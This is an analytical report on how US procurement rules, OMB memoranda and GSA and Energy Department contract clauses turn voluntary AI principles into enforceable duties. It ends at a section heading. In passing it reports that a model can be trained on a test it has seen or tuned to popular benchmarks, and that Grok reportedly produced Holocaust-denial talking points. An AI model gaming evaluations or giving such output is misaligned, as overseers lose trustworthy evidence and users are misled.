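# How nonbinding AI principles become enforceable through procurement and agency guidance

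## What separates a nonbinding AI principle from an enforceable one?

AI principles are statements of how people ought to build, test, sell or use artificial intelligence. Governments, international bodies, standards organisations and companies have issued hundreds of them, most since 2015. They tend to be general, saying for example that AI should be safe, fair, transparent and accountable. Most are soft law, which means they set expectations for conduct but no government can enforce them directly. Hard law consists of statutes and regulations, which courts and agencies can enforce with fines, damages or orders.

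Soft law can acquire legal force when another instrument adopts it. An agency that buys an AI system can write a principle into the contract. A funder can attach one to a grant, a bank supervisor can ask about one during an examination, and a court can consider one when deciding whether a company was negligent. Much of this happens in the United States. Liu explains in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) that AI bills have stalled in Congress while the White House issues voluntary frameworks and the states write their own laws.

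### Three soft-law texts

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are 38 mostly wealthy countries, issued the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), usually known as the OECD AI Principles. Its five principles cover inclusive growth, respect for human rights and the rule of law, transparency, safety and accountability. Almost every operative sentence uses the word "should". A Recommendation is a political commitment. The OECD expects adhering governments to do their best, but it has no legal remedy against one that does not. The OECD also has a binding instrument, called a Decision, which its Council did not use here. The text has still had some influence on law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts 47 adherents and notes that the European Union's AI Act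 uses the OECD's definition of an AI system.

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) reads more like a manual. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards and has no power to regulate AI companies. In a 2020 statute, Congress told NIST to write the framework but did not require anyone to follow it. *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) divides risk management into four functions: govern (assign responsibility and set policy), map (work out where a system will operate and what could go wrong), measure (test for those risks) and manage (decide what to do about them). NIST intends it for voluntary use by organisations of any size in any sector, so no agency can fine a company simply for ignoring it, though a court might make use of it later. The contents can also change with the government. In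 its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, and a revision is in progress.

Companies make pledges too. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists what the Accord says a developer should have: internal controls that track what its models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, a dedicated team to run the controls, an outside auditor to check that they work, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. These measures are much more specific than anything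 in the OECD text. But the Accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026). The government cannot use the Accord itself to punish a signatory that never hires the auditor, though other law, such as the ban on deceiving consumers, may apply to a broken public promise.

### How much AI soft law has any enforcement behind it

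Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University tried to identify all AI soft-law "programs", their word for any such text or scheme, published by the end of 2019. They found 634. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* reports that the oldest dates from 2001, but about 90% appeared between 2017 and 2019. The public sector created 36% of them. *Soft law 2.0*, a summary of the same project on the OECD's website, counts 344 recommendations or strategies and 158 sets of principles, compared with 60 standards and only 16 certification or voluntary schemes.

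About 30% of the 634 programs publicly mention a mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Gutierrez and Marchant counted staff training, internal committees and budget lines as mechanisms, along with verification by outsiders, so a company that promises to train its engineers in AI ethics is included. The share of programs that attach any real consequence to non-compliance must therefore be smaller.

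*Soft law 2.0* suggests that organisations may comply with nonbinding principles to head off a stricter statute, protect their reputation, or get something that requires compliance, such as insurance or grant money. Companies also need government contracts. Yet in The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent*, Gutierrez reports that the word "procurement" appears in only 44 of the 634 programs, or about 7%. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because a search for one word misses texts that speak of purchasing or contracts. He then classified 86 relevant statements. In 72% of them, a public body was addressing people within its own sphere of influence, and 30% called for creating or improving soft law on procurement.

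The database ends before the release of the NIST AI RMF and ChatGPT. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) is newer and counts individual provisions instead of whole texts. It covers rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. The sample includes the European Union but not the United States or China. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments never define general-purpose AI. The definitions appear mostly in guidance and strategy documents, where "precision carries the least consequence". The two studies count different things in different places, so the difference between 30% and 22% doesn't show a trend. Both suggest that most of what governments and companies write about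 AI has little to enforce it.

### The instruments and whom they bind

Seven kinds of US instrument matter for turning a nonbinding AI principle into an obligation. An order from the White House usually binds only the government's own agencies, not the companies it concerns.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress or a state legislature | Anyone the text covers | The penalties in the text |
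| Legislative rule | An agency, under power from a statute | Members of the public whom the rule covers | The penalties in the underlying statute |
| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies | Consequences inside the executive branch |
| OMB memorandum | The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Federal agencies | Pressure on the agency's budget and plans |
| Guidance document | An agency | Nobody, formally | Nothing by itself |
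| Contract clause | The buying agency and the company, by agreement | The company that signs | Withheld payment, termination, damages |
| Grant condition | The agency that gives the money | The recipient that accepts it | Loss or repayment of the money |

Statutes and legislative rules bind private companies whether or not they agree. An agency can make a legislative rule only if a statute authorizes it, and it normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and answer the significant ones. This process is slow, and a company that dislikes the rule can then challenge it in court.

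Executive orders and OMB memoranda direct federal agencies. To command a private company, a president needs a statute or a constitutional power. Liu places executive orders and OMB memoranda somewhere between soft and hard law because a president can cancel them unilaterally. An executive order can also consist only of requests that developers may decline. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, asks developers to submit unreleased frontier models for government assessment up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, and it forbids any mandatory licensing. Executive Order 14319, of July 2025, sets principles for the language models that agencies buy, so it affects developers only through those purchases.

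A guidance document explains how an agency interprets the law or plans to act. Because the agency skips the procedure that would make the document binding, it cannot punish a company solely for departing from it. The company may still feel pressure to follow it, especially if the same agency inspects the company every year.

Contract clauses and grant conditions bind only companies that agree to them, and a company that does not want the terms can decline the money. The contractor that signs is often a reseller or integrator, and the developer that trained the model may be two contracts away. Buyers try to bind the developer too with a flowdown, which requires the contractor to put the same terms into its contracts with subcontractors.

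### A four-part test

A principle has force when four things are true of it together.

1. It names a duty specific enough to breach.
2. The duty falls on an identified party.
3. A breach carries a penalty.
4. Somebody is able and willing to impose that penalty.

In 2024, the OECD added a line to its AI principles saying that mechanisms should, "where technically feasible", bolster information integrity. This is close to saying "AI should be truthful".

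An enforceable principle specifies what counts as a breach. A principle that language models should be truthful doesn't, because it might forbid all false statements, only those the developer could have prevented, or only deliberate deception. Every language model gets some facts wrong, and people disagree about what is true in exactly the cases that cause the most trouble. A buyer could replace the principle with a contract term that requires the contractor to report the model's error rate on a named set of factual questions before delivery, and forbids delivering a model that gets more than 2% of them wrong. A contractor can breach that term, but it covers much less than truthfulness, since a model could pass the test and mislead people about everything outside it. Some loss of this kind is hard to avoid when a principle becomes a rule.

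An AI system cannot be sued, so an enforceable principle must specify who owes the duty. That could be the developer that trained the model, the contractor that sold it or the agency whose staff use it. If the clause binds a contractor that only resells the model, the contractor can run the test and report the score but cannot retrain the model. Without a flowdown clause that extends the duty to the developer, the only company bound by the duty has no means of fixing the problem.

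A nonbinding AI principle carries no penalty for violations. A contract can add one by allowing the agency to withhold payment, demand a corrected model or cancel. These penalties matter more to suppliers that want the work more. A developer with a very large private business may not care much about losing one small federal contract.

Enforcement also depends on the official who manages the contract, who needs the right to test the model, staff who know how to test it, and a reason to act. Almost none of the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped have the power to act on what they find. Officials who do have that power may not use it. An agency that has rebuilt its daily work around a model may not want to cancel the contract over an error rate of 3%, and a new administration may lose interest in a clause that its predecessor wrote. A reader can check the duty, the party and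 the penalty in the text, but can judge willingness only from what officials have done, so it is the easiest part to overestimate.

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework began as voluntary guidance and later met all four conditions for federal agencies. A 2013 executive order directed NIST to write it, NIST published it in 2014, and Congress kept it voluntary in a statute that year. In Liu's account, the change came through audit and reporting requirements. Each agency's inspector general already ran an annual security audit, and in 2016 OMB and the Department of Homeland Security reorganized the audit around the framework's five functions. In 2017 Executive Order 13800 and an OMB memorandum gave agencies 90 days to report how they were implementing the framework, and OMB could flag or cut the IT budget request of an agency that did badly. That created a duty with a deadline, a named party, a penalty,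 and an office that controlled the money. Procurement rules then extended the framework to contractors, and several states gave companies that followed it a defence against data-breach lawsuits. The framework remains voluntary for private operators of critical infrastructure as a whole.

Liu contrasts this with the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a voluntary code that the Obama administration published in 2012 and tried to turn into a statute in 2015. Industry called the draft excessive, advocacy groups said it was full of loopholes, and no member of Congress sponsored it. Liu attributes the different outcomes to the White House having leverage over its own agencies and their suppliers but none over Facebook. Two cases cannot settle that, and Liu concedes that privacy was also politically divisive. If the explanation is right, the government can influence a company this way only to the extent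 that the company wants its business.

### The case for procurement

The best-developed argument for deliberately using government purchasing to govern AI comes from legal scholars, including Cary Coglianese. In *Procurement as AI Governance*, Ben Dor and Coglianese (2021) note that officials have to defend an algorithm in court and in public, while the contractor that helped build it claims its workings as a trade secret. They argue that agencies should address this before signing, when they can still require the contractor to make information available for oversight. They also expect that if procurement standards call for transparent and ethical AI, suppliers will adapt in order to sell, and their practices could spread to the rest of the industry. They call this soft law, although a clause in a signed contract does bind the contractor, and only the effect on other companies is nonbinding.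 *Procurement and Artificial Intelligence*, a later book chapter, extends the argument to fairness and accountability. Issues in Science and Technology's *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool* adds that federal purchasing rules had worked against these goals, since until December 2018 they generally gave contracts to the lowest qualifying bidder, even for information technology.

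The step from one supplier to a whole industry is the weakest part of the argument, because it assumes that a company will find it cheaper to keep one set of practices than two. Schwab and colleagues describe a similar dispute over whether EU rules will spread abroad. One side holds that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the documentation, which costs little. The other replies that safety measures built into the model itself are expensive to customise for each market, so the strictest buyer sets the standard. By that reasoning, a clause about training might spread through the industry, but a clause about disclosure would be unlikely to. Albert Sanchez-Graells, who studies procurement law, concluded in 2023 that procurement is not the right regulatory actor and lacks the best tools for "digital regulation by contract". He instead recommends external oversight and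 mandatory requirements for the technology that public bodies adopt.

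## How does a White House memorandum reach an AI company?

A White House memorandum reaches an AI company through the federal agencies that buy from it. OMB tells agencies what their AI contracts must contain. Each agency then instructs its contracting officers, the officials who can sign contracts for the government, and they propose a clause to the company. OMB, the agency, or the contracting officer can delay or narrow the instruction, and both have happened since 2020.

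| Text | Date | What it told agencies to do | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13960 | December 2020 | Follow nine principles and list their uses of AI | Later memoranda still cite it |
| M-24-10 | March 2024 | Manage the risks of AI that affects rights or safety | M-25-21 replaced it |
| M-24-18 | September 2024 | Buy AI on terms that fit M-24-10 | M-25-22 replaced it |
| M-25-21 | April 2025 | Manage the risks of "high-impact" AI | Current |
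| M-25-22 | April 2025 | Buy AI on terms that fit M-25-21 | Current |
| Executive Order 14319 | July 2025 | Buy only "unbiased" language models | Current |
| M-26-04 | December 2025 | Write the order's two principles into contracts | Expires in December 2027 |

### Nine principles and an inventory

Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed near the end of his first term, sets nine principles for AI that civilian agencies build, buy or use (Federal Register, 2020). The AI must be lawful, purposeful, accurate, secure, understandable, traceable, regularly monitored, transparent and accountable. The list resembles the OECD's, except that agencies "shall" adhere to this one. But phrases such as "as appropriate" and "to the extent practicable" soften much of the text, and it would be hard to prove that an agency's software was not "sufficiently understandable".

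The order's firmer duties were administrative. Each agency had to list its uses of AI every year and publish what it could of the list. If a system was inconsistent with the order, the agency had 120 days to plan how to fix or retire it. OMB had 180 days to post a roadmap for more detailed guidance. The order did not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or national security systems.

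OMB missed its June 2021 deadline, as Hickok recounts in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026). OMB didn't issue its guidance on agencies' own use of AI until 2024. Hickok runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that spent those years pressing OMB to act.

Congress gave the principles some statutory support. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 (reproduced by CustomsMobile) told OMB to consider the nine principles when writing that guidance and to find a way to make AI contracts match it. These requirements probably help explain why the second Trump administration replaced the Biden memoranda instead of simply cancelling them.

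### What changed between 2024 and 2025

In M-24-10, the Biden administration's memorandum *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), OMB gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to apply a set of minimum practices to "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI or stop using it. These categories covered systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that affect people's rights or safety. An agency could waive a practice, but it had to publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it.

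Six months later, OMB extended the same rules to purchasing in M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024). Contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI had to comply by the same 1 December deadline. For all other AI contracts, the rules applied to solicitations (published requests for bids) issued from 23 March 2025.

OMB rescinded M-24-18 on 3 April 2025, so its rules for ordinary AI contracts lasted 11 days and can have applied to very few contracts. The replacement covered solicitations issued from 30 September, so for almost six months neither memorandum set the terms of ordinary new AI contracts.

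In a White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed the slow adoption of AI on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". The new memoranda nevertheless kept most of the old requirements. M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), merges the two risk categories into "high-impact AI" and keeps the principal-basis test. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, monitor it afterwards, write an impact assessment, train its operators, maintain human oversight, offer an appeal where appropriate and take feedback. They must still stop using a system that fails. Chief AI officers, governance boards, annual inventories and published waivers also remain.

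In M-25-21, OMB dropped M-24-10's requirements that an agency's AI strategy explain how it would judge whether AI was meeting its equity goals and that an equity official sit on its governance board. OMB also loosened some controls. Fifteen categories of use, such as identifying criminal suspects, count as high-impact unless an official decides otherwise. Only the chief AI officer could make this kind of exception under M-24-10, but now another official can make it and notify the chief AI officer in writing. Small pilots are exempt, and the deadline for documenting the minimum practices moved to April 2026, sixteen months after the old one. The Federation of American Scientists described the result as similar to the Biden guidance but more flexible and more agency-driven.

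OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) is the memorandum that most directly affects a company's daily business. The earlier M-24-18 included extra practices for buying generative AI and biometric systems, but in M-25-22 OMB promised only to write "playbooks". OMB told agencies to favour American AI and to guard against dependence on one vendor. Contracts should permanently bar vendors from training commercial models on an agency's nonpublic data without the agency's consent.

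The testing terms are the strongest part. A contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter, and the vendor must provide the access and time for this. The agency must choose the test data, which the vendor should not be able to see, because a developer can train a model on a test it has seen, and the score then shows very little. An agency short of technical staff will be drawn to the alternative the terms allow, which is to let the vendor run the tests as long as the agency watches closely and gets results detailed enough for someone else to check, "if practicable".

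### The two principles of Executive Order 14319

The 2020 principles mostly concern how agencies use AI, while Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), concerns how developers build it. The order criticizes an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. It requires agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs) whose developers followed two Unbiased AI Principles.

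Truth-seeking means a model must be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis. It must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means a model must be a nonpartisan tool and not manipulate its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

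That exception is large, because a developer could build in an ideological judgment and disclose it. The order directed OMB to let vendors meet the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. The truth-seeking principle has no such exception, although OMB had to account for technical limitations and avoid "over-prescription".

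### M-26-04 step by step

OMB had 120 days, until 20 November 2025, to turn the order into guidance. It issued M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), three weeks late, on 11 December. The memorandum repeats the two principles almost word for word but leaves out "such as DEI".

The memorandum covers any LLM that an agency procures, however the agency deploys it. Agencies can choose to extend the rules to image or voice generators and to models they build themselves. The rules do not cover AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration, or free open-source models, though agencies should check those models before using them. National security systems are also exempt, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable.

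Every solicitation or order for an LLM after 11 December 2025 must include terms on compliance with the principles. In every solicitation, the agency must request four things from the vendor:

1. An acceptable use policy, in which the developer sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses of the product.
2. Model, system or data cards, which are summaries of how the developer trained and tested the model and what risks it found. OMB notes that vendors rarely produce all three kinds.
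3. Resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides.
4. A way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. A general inbox is enough.

Large developers usually have most of these four items already. A vendor could supply all of them without anyone measuring whether the model is truthful or neutral.

An agency that wants to know more can ask for enhanced disclosures, which OMB suggests considering for public-facing models. These cover the training steps that affect accuracy, the system prompt, the kinds of output that safety filters block, and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). The agency can also ask for the methods and results of the vendor's bias evaluations, such as tests using matching questions about opposing political sides. It can ask a reseller what it changed in the developer's model. OMB also suggests asking whether any training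 took place abroad and whether the developer altered the model to comply with a foreign government's regulation, though these questions have little obvious connection to truth or neutrality.

The memorandum is less strict about existing contracts. Agencies "should, to the extent practicable" add the new terms before they use an option to extend the contract. By 11 March 2026 every agency had to update its procurement policies and give its staff a way to report violations. The memorandum lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise. OMB also told agencies to label the relevant requirements as material to payment, which affects what the government can do about a breach.

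OMB left the wording of contract clauses to each agency and promised sample terms from the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency. José Arrieta, a former federal acquisition official, told Federal News Network that the memorandum was operational guidance and not a rule. Agencies would still need new contract templates, a way to vet vendors and a way to audit a model, and Arrieta thought it was an open question whether they would change their behaviour.

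### What the Energy Department made of it

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Acquisition Letter 2026-05) gives contracting officers a clause to insert. The department issued it on 8 May 2026, 58 days after OMB's deadline for updated policies and nearly five months after the rules for new solicitations took effect.

The clause turns OMB's principles into promises a company could realistically make. Truth-seeking becomes a duty to supply a system "oriented toward generating factual, grounded, and accurate outputs with documented limitations". The contractor warrants that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual output, so a false answer is not a breach by itself. If the government reports repeated or systemic errors, the contractor must make reasonable corrections at no extra cost.

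Neutrality means that a system "will not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. Because the bias must be systematic, a single bad answer is again not a violation. The contractor must test for such bias, give the department summary results on request and fix any material bias that the government finds. The tests must use "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which makes it unclear who should write them.

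Parts of the clause go further than OMB required. The contractor must give advance written notice of changes likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety, and must recheck the system against the clause every year. Under every contract, the government can obtain on request much of what OMB treated as optional, including information about system prompts and red teaming. The clause also applies to subcontractors "at all tiers", so it can reach a developer that supplies its model through a subcontract.

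Other parts are narrower. OMB's rules cover any LLM that an agency buys, but the letter applies only where AI is a "predominant function" of the purchase. It excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run the department's national laboratories, because the department found the policy too complex to apply to research. The clause has no questions about foreign training or regulation. Like M-26-04 before it, the clause also omits a term that Executive Order 14319 called for, which would charge a vendor the cost of removing its model after a termination for noncompliance.

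The letter tells contracting officers that AI systems "need to comply" with NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and the department's cybersecurity rules. The clause doesn't mention the framework, so a contractor would have to follow it only if a contracting officer required it in another part of the contract.

### Why outsiders usually cannot enforce a memorandum

If a company sells an agency a model that plainly fails the truth-seeking principle, the government cannot sue the company for violating M-26-04, because an OMB memorandum binds only agencies. OMB made this point in a footnote to M-24-18, writing that the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for contractors or the public". The government can enforce a contract clause like Energy's, but if the contracting officer left it out, the government has to find some other term that the company broke.

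People outside government have even less power to enforce the principles. Executive Orders 13960 and 14319 both end with a standard paragraph under which they create no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the United States, and courts generally respect such paragraphs. A person misinformed by an agency's chatbot therefore can't sue the agency for buying a model that violates the principles.

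The ways around this are limited. A plaintiff could rely on a statute that imposes the same duty. For example, the annual inventories are now required by the Advancing American AI Act as well as by an executive order. But the plaintiff would have to show a concrete injury from a missing inventory, which would be difficult. A losing bidder can protest if an agency ignored the terms of its own solicitation, so including a principle in the solicitation gives competitors some leverage, but most members of the public are not bidders and can't use this route.

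That leaves the executive branch to police itself. Under M-25-21, an agency decides whether its own system is high-impact and whether it meets the requirements, which the agency's chief AI officer can waive. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. If it does, outsiders can at least read the summary and object.

### How well agencies have complied

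Agencies have often been late, most clearly with their AI inventories. By Hickok's count, the inventories listed 2,133 uses of AI at the start of 2025, excluding those of the military and intelligence agencies. After President Trump returned to office, the administration removed the information from AI.gov. M-25-21 still required agencies to publish inventories, but the government released nothing by the November 2025 deadline. By March 2026, some agencies had posted new lists, but the consolidated inventory was still incomplete.

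An inventory is about the easiest task agencies have been given here, since it requires them to know what software they use and write it down. Testing a language model for political bias takes skills that many of them lacked in 2024. *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024), which drew on interviews with current and former officials and outside experts, concluded that individual agencies could not properly evaluate AI vendors and relied on those vendors to identify and reduce bias. The paper predates M-25-22 and M-26-04, so it cannot show whether either memorandum helped.

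Agencies have meanwhile been quick to buy AI. Federal News Network reported that by December 2025, within a few months of launch, 43 agencies had signed up for the General Services Administration's cheap AI deals, some of which cost $1 or less.

### Should vendors grade their own models?

Hickok objects to M-26-04 mainly because it leaves vendors to evaluate themselves. OMB set no minimum level of detail for the model cards, so a vendor can give generic answers. Vendors supply the benchmark scores, often from tests the industry designed, and a company can tune a model to do well on a popular test. User complaints can go to the vendor's inbox, and the vendor decides whether to act on them. Hickok quotes the government as saying that USAi, its shared AI platform, has no "guardrails beyond those provided by our model providers".

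Hickok's example is Grok, xAI's model. A coalition that included her organisation told OMB that Grok had produced Holocaust-denial talking points and claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, and was therefore neither objective nor neutral. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Hickok writes that, as of March 2026, the administration had taken no such action and was expanding its use of Grok.

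The administration has answered demands for more disclosure by saying that the government should not make companies give up their secrets. Executive Order 14319 told OMB to avoid requiring "specific model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable", and OMB repeated the limit in M-26-04. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. A buyer that insisted on them would create a security risk and might lose its best suppliers. Companies that sell through resellers might also refuse, and OMB concedes that what an agency can learn through a reseller depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate.

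This is a good reason not to demand weights, but it doesn't justify relying on the vendor's scores. An agency can test a model by asking it questions. OMB recommends this in M-25-21 when an agency cannot see the code, model or data, and in M-25-22 it already tells agencies to secure the right to run tests the vendor has not seen. Since M-26-04 supplements M-25-22, Hickok's objection is strongest against agencies that have this right and never use it. Agencies would need people to write the questions and judge the answers, and neither memorandum provides money for this.

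Under M-26-04, agencies must add the new terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable." Hickok calls this phrase a massive loophole because most of the leading developers had already signed contracts when OMB issued the memorandum. xAI's deal for Grok, at 42 cents per agency, began in September 2025 and runs for 18 months. An agency that decides changing the deal is impractical can keep using Grok without the new terms until about March 2027, nine months before the memorandum expires.

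## How does a principle become a contract clause?

A principle becomes a contract clause when an agency drafts the wording and tells its contracting officers to use it, and a company signs a contract that contains it. The General Services Administration (GSA) took the first two steps for language models in 2026. Its clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, went through two public drafts before taking effect on 19 October. By then GSA had removed most of the neutrality principle that Executive Order 14319 required agencies to include in their contracts.

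### Where federal contract terms come from

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which GSA, the Defense Department and NASA issue jointly. It contains hundreds of standard clauses, each with an instruction on when to use it. Agencies add their own supplements, and GSA's is the GSAR. FAR clauses are in part 52, so GSAR clauses are in part 552. In the clause's number, "239" refers to part 39, on information technology, and "70" marks a rule with no counterpart in the FAR.

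Changing the FAR or a supplement normally requires a formal rulemaking, which can take years. A class deviation is much faster, because a senior official can approve it in a memo. Koses (2026), *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (RGO-2026-01), requires GSA's buyers to follow new text instead of the published regulation. They may use the text immediately and must use it from a set date. The deviation stays in force until GSA rescinds it or makes it a regulation. Other agencies also issue class deviations, such as DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 39*, which requires contracting officers to use a rewritten FAR chapter on information technology from February 2026.

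A deviation does not change contracts already signed. Under the Koses memo, the new text applies to solicitations issued on or after the effective date. A contracting officer can add it to an existing contract only "with appropriate consideration", meaning the contractor gets something in return.

GSA can put a new clause into contracts with thousands of companies through its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts from which other agencies can order at terms GSA has already negotiated. When policy changes, GSA "refreshes" the standing solicitation that new sellers answer, then sends existing sellers the same changes in a mass modification. McCarter & English's *Total GSA Schedule Makeover* (2025) explains that this keeps the terms uniform however old a contract is. A seller can refuse a modification, but GSA does not have to renew that seller's contract.

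### Clauses that courts add

Occasionally a clause binds a contractor even though nobody put it in the contract. In *G.L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), the Army had cancelled a contract to build housing at a base in Louisiana. The contract lacked the standard clause that lets the government cancel for its own convenience, and the builder sought the profits it would have earned. The Court of Claims read the missing clause into the contract, so the builder could not recover those profits. Under the Christian doctrine, as it is now known, courts read in a missing clause when a regulation requires it and it expresses a significant or deeply ingrained part of procurement policy.

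GSA's AI clause would probably fail that test. It has been mandatory for GSA's buyers only since October 2026, GSA can withdraw it with another memo, and it changed substantially between drafts. The *Christian* court also relied on the regulation having the force of law, which is harder to argue for a deviation. If a contracting officer forgets to include the AI clause, the government probably can't rely on it.

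### From the March draft to the final clause

GSA published the first draft of the clause on 6 March 2026 and planned to add it to the schedule within weeks. It used the comment process for schedule refreshes rather than a rulemaking (Sheppard Mullin, *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts*, 2026). Companies could comment until 3 April, but GSA (2026) told them not to expect a formal response.

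GSA left the clause out of that refresh after industry objected, and Federal Schedules' *GSA MAS Refresh 32* (2026) records that the clause was also missing from the next refresh, in June. GSA published a rewritten draft in the Federal Register on 17 June, held a listening session in July and took comments until 3 August. It added the final text to the Koses memo on 28 September. GSA does not expect to publish a marked-up comparison of the old and new rules, and the memo suggests that readers use AI tools to find the differences.

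| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Contracts where a language model processes government data | Purchases where a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Other companies covered | Any "service provider" | Four roles, each with its own flowdown clause | Subcontractors that handle government data |
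| Truth and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to meet both principles | A stricter duty, without "commercial efforts" | "Reasonable efforts" at factual answers |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cap on decommissioning costs | None | A percentage | 25% of the affected order |

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to disclose every AI system they used in performing the contract and to use only American ones. A consultancy could have broken the clause by using a foreign translation tool while writing a report for an agency. The June draft covered only language models, and *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes its exceptions for incidental use.

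The final clause excludes tools that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. The June draft also exempted language models inside common commercial products, such as word processors, according to PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026). The final text instead expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI features, which could include much of the office software that agencies buy. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes the clause as "self-deleting" when the contractor's use is purely internal or the government doesn't need the product's language-model features, so GSA can put the same text into schedule contracts with companies that sell no AI.

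#### Precedence and the licence to use

In all three versions, the clause overrides conflicting terms of service. This matters because AI companies usually sell on their own standard terms, which customers accept with a click. The March draft also included an irrevocable licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies". The same issue divided the Pentagon and Anthropic early in 2026. GSA dropped the sweeping licence in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), so the clause had fewer conflicting terms to override.

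The March draft also required contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure that the system implemented, on request and "to the maximum extent possible", any AI directive OMB issued during the contract. An OMB memorandum normally binds only agencies, but under this term a new one could have changed a company's obligations after it signed. The draft also let the government ask for existing documentation "consistent with" NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.

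#### Which companies the duties reach

In March, GSA made the contractor responsible for the conduct of every service provider, including companies it had no contract with. The June draft divided these companies into developers, operators, integrators and service providers, and wrote a separate flowdown clause for each. But Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* observes that some of them might still not know they were supporting a federal contract.

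GSA removed the four roles from the final clause. The flowdown now applies to subcontractors that work on the model and handle government data. Nvidia had asked for something similar, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Tying obligations to data is sensible for rules on storing and deleting it, but a poor fit for a duty about how a developer trains its model. Suppose a contractor runs a developer's model on its own servers and the developer never sees the agency's data. The developer would seem to fall outside the flowdown, even though it is the only company that can retrain the model. The contractor could carry out the duty only by changing the settings or choosing another model.

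Open models make this harder, since anyone can download one without signing a contract with its developer. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' trade group, called the June flowdown unworkable for developers of open-weight models and asked GSA to phase the clause in (PSC 2026). GSA responded with new definitions, under which a "fully open" model is one whose developer publishes its architecture, weights, code and data. Contractors do not have to pass the limits on foreign control down to the suppliers of such models, or of other open-source components. The exception does not cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights but not the training code and data. Most of the best-known open models are open-weight, so the exception may help few contractors.

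#### Notice, testing and suspension

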